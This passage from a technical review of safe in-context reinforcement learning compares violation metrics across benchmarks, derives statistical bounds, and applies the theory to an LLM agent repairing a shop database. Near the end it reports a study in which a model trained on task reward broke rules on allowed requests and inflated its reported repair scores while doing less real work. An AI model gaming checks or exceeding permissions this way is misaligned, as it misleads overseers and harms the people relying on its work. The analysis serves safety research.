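| Car | 20.7% | 16.4% | 28 | 24 | 5.84 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 15.8% | 20 | 13 | 2.46 | 1.99 |
| Ant | 35.6% | 18.4% | 6 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.23 |

With the Ant, A-Lag exceeds its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much each time, so the excess cost is about 2.2 for both. A-Lag is clearly better if exceeding the budget at all ruins the job, as when it trips a circuit breaker, but the two are about equally bad if the harm grows with each unit over budget. The multiplier partly explains this pattern. With the multiplier held at zero, the violation rate was 21.0% and the excess cost was 1.56, so turning it on made violations rarer but raised the mean excess per violation from about 7 to 12.

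The HalfCheetah results show why mean cost is not enough. A-Lag exceeds the budget more often than Safe AD, even though its mean cost is slightly lower, by a margin too small to rely on. A-Lag's violation rate was 18.2% with the multiplier at zero, and the multiplier lowered it, so the multiplier is not the cause of the higher rate.

Mean cost is most misleading for the Point robot. A-Lag's mean cost there is 9.69, about a third of the average budget of 30, but roughly one episode in seven still goes over budget, typically by almost 30.

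### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes 100 independent deployments and never exceeds its budget. If the true probability of a violation in a deployment is $p$, a result this clean has probability $(1-p)^{100}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%$$

An operator who ran 1,000 deployments after such a test could still expect violations in up to about 30 of them. The bound shrinks slowly, at about $3/n$ for $n$ clean deployments. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean deployments, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single violation among the first 100 raises the bound to 4.7%. A 3% bound may be good enough for a recoverable collision, but probably not for the pit.

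Counting episodes instead of deployments makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Episodes in one deployment share the room, the budget and the context, so one early mistake can affect all the later ones. Suppose the agent hits a fatal combination of obstacles in every episode in one room out of ten, and is safe in the others. Two deployments of 50 episodes each have an 81% chance of using only safe rooms, and a tester who treated the 100 episodes as independent would then report an upper bound of 3% when the true rate is 10%. With 100 separate rooms, the chance of missing the problem is about 0.003%.

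Repeated deployments in the same room have a similar weakness. DarkRoom has 72,000 test episodes per method but only 32 test rooms. Even if the agent had failed in none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of rooms in which it fails would be 8.9%. Kwon and colleagues account for this by resampling whole tasks 10,000 times to compute their 95% intervals. The shaded bands in their figures are less reliable because they use the standard error over deployments, which treats 15 runs in one room as independent.

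Three training runs per method are also too few to average out the variation between trained models. A-Lag with its multiplier at zero trains its policy on the same objective as Safe AD, yet their violation rates on HalfCheetah differ by 5.9 percentage points. That is larger than the 3.5-point gap between A-Lag and Safe AD. The smaller gap would look decisive if the 13,500 test episodes per method were independent, because the standard error of the difference would then be about 0.4 points. An operator who will deploy one particular trained model should therefore test that model, and test it again after retraining.

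The bound also holds only for tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks, and only if nobody used the test tasks to improve the agent. If a designer finds a violation, fixes the agent and retests it in the same rooms, a result with no violations may only show that the agent now avoids them in those rooms, so each new version needs to be tested on new tasks.

### Comparing scores across papers

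The three papers use the same names for their environments, or nearly so, but their conditions differ:

| | SCARED paper | Q-Barrier paper | Distillation paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets in the grid world | 1 to 10 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 15 |
| Budgets in the running tasks | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 15 |
| Speed limits, as multiples of the default | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Teacher for Safe AD | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | Search rules, then an expert |
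| Constraint on expected cost | Each episode | Average over episodes | Each episode |
| Main measures of safety | Mean and highest episode cost | Mean episode cost | Mean cost, violation rate, excess cost |

A higher speed limit lets a robot run faster without incurring cost, so a higher return in the running tasks may come from easier limits instead of a better agent. A larger budget also makes the same cost less likely to count as a violation. Moeini and colleagues give the running robots 20 episodes of up to 75 steps, while the distillation paper gives them ten of up to 200, so each of its episodes leaves more time to incur cost.

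Even the grid world's returns are on different scales. In SafeDarkRoom, the episode ends at the goal, so no return can exceed 1. In the distillation paper's DarkRoom, the teacher stays on the goal after reaching it, and one Safe AD model had a final return of 1.087.

Comparing scores within a paper is safer than comparing them across papers. The Q-Barrier paper includes its own run of SCARED, so the difference between its Q-Barrier and SCARED scores is informative. But no paper tests SCARED, Q-Barrier and A-Lag on the same tasks, and subtracting one paper's score from another's would mix the effect of the method with the effects of everything in the table.

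### Baselines that update their weights

All three papers also report results for SafeMeta and penalised MAML, the baselines that change their weights on each test task. MAML trains starting weights from which a few gradient steps lead to a good policy, and the penalised version subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. SafeMeta is Xu and Zhu's method for anytime safety. Neither method includes earlier episodes in its input.

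Both did poorly on these benchmarks. Moeini and colleagues found that neither method's behaviour changed with the budget, so an operator couldn't make either more careful by lowering it. In the Q-Barrier paper, Kwon and colleagues report that SafeMeta earned a higher return than Q-Barrier on HalfCheetah, but its average cost was around 6, against a budget of 1. In the distillation paper's running tasks, SafeMeta's return stayed near 210 at a mean cost of about 2.5, while penalised MAML kept its cost below 1 but had a negative return. These last scores come from a preliminary study with a different protocol, so they can't be used to compare either method with A-Lag.

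SafeMeta's constraint violations do not contradict its theorem, but the tests don't show which of the theorem's assumptions failed. The comparison with SCARED may also be less evenly matched than it looks. Moeini and colleagues describe the baselines' 205,510 parameters as comparable to SCARED's, but elsewhere report about 6 million for SCARED.

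## Applying the analysis to language-model agents

A large language model (LLM) can attempt a task, read the result and try again with its earlier attempts in the context. Unlike the small networks in the safe ICRL benchmarks, it usually has no special training for this. The theory of safe exploration can apply to such an agent only if the agent is doing ICRL and the system it works on meets the theory's assumptions.

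Suppose an online shop's order database has a damaged index, so some searches fail. An LLM agent can run commands, read their output and start a health check. It can rebuild the index quickly by locking the orders table, which makes customers' orders fail while the table is locked, or more slowly without locking it. The cost is the number of failed orders, and the budget is 20 per attempt. Deleting data that has no backup is the equivalent of the pit.

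### Retrying with rewards in the prompt

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues tested whether LLMs can learn from numerical rewards alone. After each attempt, their program adds the response and its reward to the prompt, and the model tries again. In one version, the program alternates between instructing the model to try something new and instructing it to give the best response based on the earlier ones.

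One test was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and scored its own steps from 0 to 3, without access to the true result. Over 50 attempts per problem, it solved 90% of 100 problems at least once. Independent attempts solved 49%, while Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticises its own work in words, solved 47% and 44%. Performance dropped when the experimenters set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments where the environment supplies the reward, the method eventually beat the baselines by about 20%.

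This fits the definition of ICRL, but the experiments don't identify the algorithm the model is running, and a regret bound is proved for a particular algorithm. The 90% figure counts a problem as solved if at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, so failed attempts on a solved problem don't lower the score, whereas each failed attempt in the database can lose orders.

A success rate that rises over repeated attempts doesn't prove learning, because a model that remembers nothing also gets more chances to succeed. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared several kinds of memory with plain retrying. All methods started from the same first attempt, and the model had up to six attempts at tasks on simulated websites. Reflexion raised the success rate on a shopping task from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX. None of the three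 existing memory methods beat plain retrying in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's new method did, though two of its six gains were too small to be statistically clear. In one failure of an existing method, the model stayed on the wrong product for five more attempts because of its written account of its first mistake, while plain retrying succeeded on the second attempt.

An operator should run the same comparison, and check that the weights are frozen, before treating the database agent as an in-context learner. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) update an agent's weights during an episode, because LLM agents often repeat failed actions as the episode gets longer. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents that learn through both their context and their weights. A guarantee for a frozen policy doesn't cover either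 kind of agent.

### How well current models explore

In early tests, language models explored poorly. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems. In the main one, the best of five arms paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 soon stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60% of runs. The only configuration that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each arm's results that ordinary code had computed.

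Later models still had trouble. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model fails to act on what it knows. The database agent, for example, could correctly explain that a command is dangerous and then run it. In *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), models searched a tree in which some branches start well but lead nowhere. GPT-5 reached 58% of the highest possible reward with 36 queries and 77% with 60, while a search rule a few lines long reached 94% and 97%, respectively.

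The wording of the options also affects how well a model chooses. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested three models on three-armed bandits, measuring regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of about 0.15, the same as the classical algorithm UCB1. When the best arm was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90. The rewards in these tests had no noise, so trying each arm once would have revealed the best one. Misleading names mostly had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but its regret reached 0.56 in one clothing-recommendation test.

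A database command called "repair" might mislead an agent in the same way if it discards the rows it can't fix. The sign of the feedback could also matter, because Austin and colleagues found that negative rewards led to much more exploration than positive ones. An operator who reports failed orders as negative rewards may therefore prompt the agent to try more commands.

The strongest recent result shows much better exploration. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it carried forward only its own visible notes, and up to 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the best models explore poorly. But the games are deterministic and closed-ended,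 and the benchmark counts actions, not damage. By that measure, an agent that finds the right repair in three commands does well even if its first command locks the orders table.

### Six assumptions in a live system

The table shows which of the theory's assumptions hold for the database agent.

| Assumption | Status | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A defined state | The transcript provides one; a small, finite one needs engineering | Bounds for finite CMDPs, precomputed shields |
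| An observed cost | Needs engineering; fails for damage that stays hidden | Cost estimates, remaining-budget inputs, A-Lag's multiplier |
| A stated budget | Holds as an instruction; obedience needs training or outside enforcement | SCARED's per-episode constraint |
| Episode resets | Hold on a test copy; often fail in the live system | Episodic regret and violation bounds, SOOPER, Ni and Kamgarpour's mixtures |
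| A known task distribution | Fails for the LLM's pretraining; can be engineered for tests | The regret bounds for imitation and DPT |
| A teacher with a known bound | Fails by default; fine-tuning can supply a teacher | Transfer of a teacher's regret or violation bound |

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the growing text of the interaction as the state. This is enough for a history-dependent policy, so the constrained problem is well defined. However, the regret bounds for OptCMDP and OptPess-LP grow with the number of states and actions, and the agent's action space is unbounded because it can write any text as a command. A designer could keep both numbers small by restricting the agent to a dozen repair commands with fixed options and summarising the database in a few status variables. This would also make a shield feasible, provided that the designer knows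 everything each command can do. The summary would still have to account for changes that customers make to the database while the agent works.

**Cost.** In work on LLM agents, "cost" often means the price of running the agent. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks a remaining budget, much as SCARED does, but it counts each successful tool call as 1, so deleting a table would count the same as reading a row. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), costs reduce the final reward instead of forming a separate constraint. The database agent needs a monitor that counts failed orders and reports the number after every command. It would be risky to let the agent score its own commands, as GPT-4.1 did in the Game of 24, because an agent that wrongly believes a command is harmless would record no cost for it. The monitor will still miss some damage, such as altered prices that nobody notices until the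 monthly accounts.

**Budget.** An operator can write "at most 20 failed orders" in the prompt. SCARED responds to its budget because training penalised it for exceeding the limit, but a general-purpose LLM may have had no comparable training. Software can enforce a limit on tool calls exactly, because the amount each call adds to the total is known before it runs. It can't do this for failed orders. If 18 orders have failed and the next command locks the table for long enough to fail 300 more, a check after the command comes too late. A budget that applies to each attempt separately also allows more failures with every retry. If nine unsuccessful attempts each cause 15 orders to fail before the tenth succeeds without any, every attempt is within budget, but the shop has lost 135 orders.

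**Resets.** Bai and colleagues use a "reset without rollback", in which every attempt starts from the beginning of the task but the agent can't return to a point in the middle. In the live database, the second attempt starts from whatever state the first one left, so the attempts form one long episode. The operator could restore a snapshot between attempts, but a snapshot from an hour ago lacks any orders placed since then. Restoring it also can't undo an email or payment the agent has triggered. The agent can practise on a separate copy with true resets, but the episodic bounds then cover only the practice. The final repair still has to run on the live system, where mistakes may be irreversible.

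**Task distribution.** The bound for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer depends on how likely a task was in pretraining. Nobody can calculate that probability for a database fault in an LLM's vast pretraining text, so the bound cannot be computed. For testing, an engineer can create a known distribution by introducing random faults into copies of the database. If the agent handles 299 independently drawn faults without a violation, the operator can be 95% confident that its violation rate on such faults is below 1%. This result does not cover new kinds of fault, where lessons from earlier repairs can also mislead the agent. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) let an agent use a new rule at once within an episode, but keep it for later episodes only if observations from elsewhere support it. This improved task performance, though a reliable rule can still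 lead to harmful commands.

**Teacher.** An LLM's pretraining text is not the history of one known learning algorithm, so there is no teacher whose regret bound could carry over to it. Engineers can supply a teacher by fine-tuning the model on the choices of an algorithm such as UCB. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that LLMs trained in this way can match UCB's regret. Those trained by reinforcement learning to imitate UCB often had lower average regret than UCB itself, but some gave up on an action too soon after a few poor rewards, and UCB's guarantee relies on not doing so. The alternative is to run the algorithm explicitly. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes work by Arumugam and Griffiths in which an LLM carried out the steps of posterior sampling, which can work substantially better than prompting an LLM and hoping it explores. A proof could then apply if the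 LLM performed each step correctly, but it would bound only the lost reward and not the number of failed orders.

### Building a cost signal that software can check

Of the six assumptions, recent work helps most directly with the observed cost. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks for LLM agents in which software can detect every violation of a stated rule. In one group of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs by using local resources and sending requests to an external service. The instructions set an allowance for the requests, but the tools don't enforce it.

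In every task, the agent must be able to reach the basic goal within the rules, and some violation must earn more reward than any permitted strategy. The construction software verifies the second condition by finding an upper limit on the reward of all permitted runs, then executing a violating run that exceeds it. The database could provide a similar task. If the reward depends on how quickly the agent restores the index, locking the table earns more than the slow rebuild, even though the slow rebuild also works.

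The checks cover the whole history of a run. If the agent has made $u$ requests and makes $q$ more, the software records a violation when $u+q$ exceeds the allowance. Neither switching accounts nor receiving a refund resets the count. In another group of tasks, the agent repairs a program and must publish a test report for the current version. Publishing an outdated report is a violation that stays on record even if the agent later replaces the report. The agent can't edit the rules or the checks.

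Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. One version received only the task reward $R$. The other received

$$R(\tau) - \lambda I(\tau), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

where $\tau$ is the complete run and $I(\tau)$ is 1 if it contains any violation and 0 otherwise. For an ideal learner, obeying the rules is the best strategy only if $\lambda$ is larger than the extra reward available from a violation. The penalty is a fixed price per run, not a limit, so an agent that has already broken the rule has no further reason to hold back.

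The main comparison used 24 tasks with two attempts each. "Verified work" is the amount of work that an independent check confirmed, with 1 as the maximum.

| | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Runs with a violation, restricted permission | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Verified work, restricted permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
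| Verified work, wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the basic goal in every restricted run, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations. Training on task reward alone made the model more productive, partly through requests it had no permission to make. The model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance in 93.8% of runs when the permission was wider, so it hadn't simply learned to make few requests. It still broke the rule in four of 48 restricted runs. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be about 18%.

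The study shows that engineers can build a checkable cost signal and train with it. Because both kinds of training changed the model's weights, the study does not show that a model with fixed weights learns constraints in context.

Some later tests did require the trained models to respond to new information, because the rules changed during a run. On 32 new tasks with changing requirements for evidence, the model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of runs safely, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. When the tasks also involved changing permissions, the figures were 56% and 45%, respectively. But the agent could read about the changes in its instructions or in messages from the task's owner, so it didn't have to discover the rules by incurring costs. Shen also notes that nobody has tested whether the effects of training on task reward grow with model size.

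The software-repair tasks show why the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. After the model was trained on task reward alone, its reported scores approached the maximum while it did less actual repair. A database agent that could edit its own health check might similarly learn to make the check pass instead of fixing the database.

An experimenter could test whether an LLM learns a constraint in context by freezing the model's weights and introducing faults into copies of the database. One group of agents would receive the number of failed orders after each attempt, and a control group would receive the same history without those numbers. If violations fell faster in the first group, including on kinds of faults absent from any fine-tuning, the agents would be learning from the failed-order counts.
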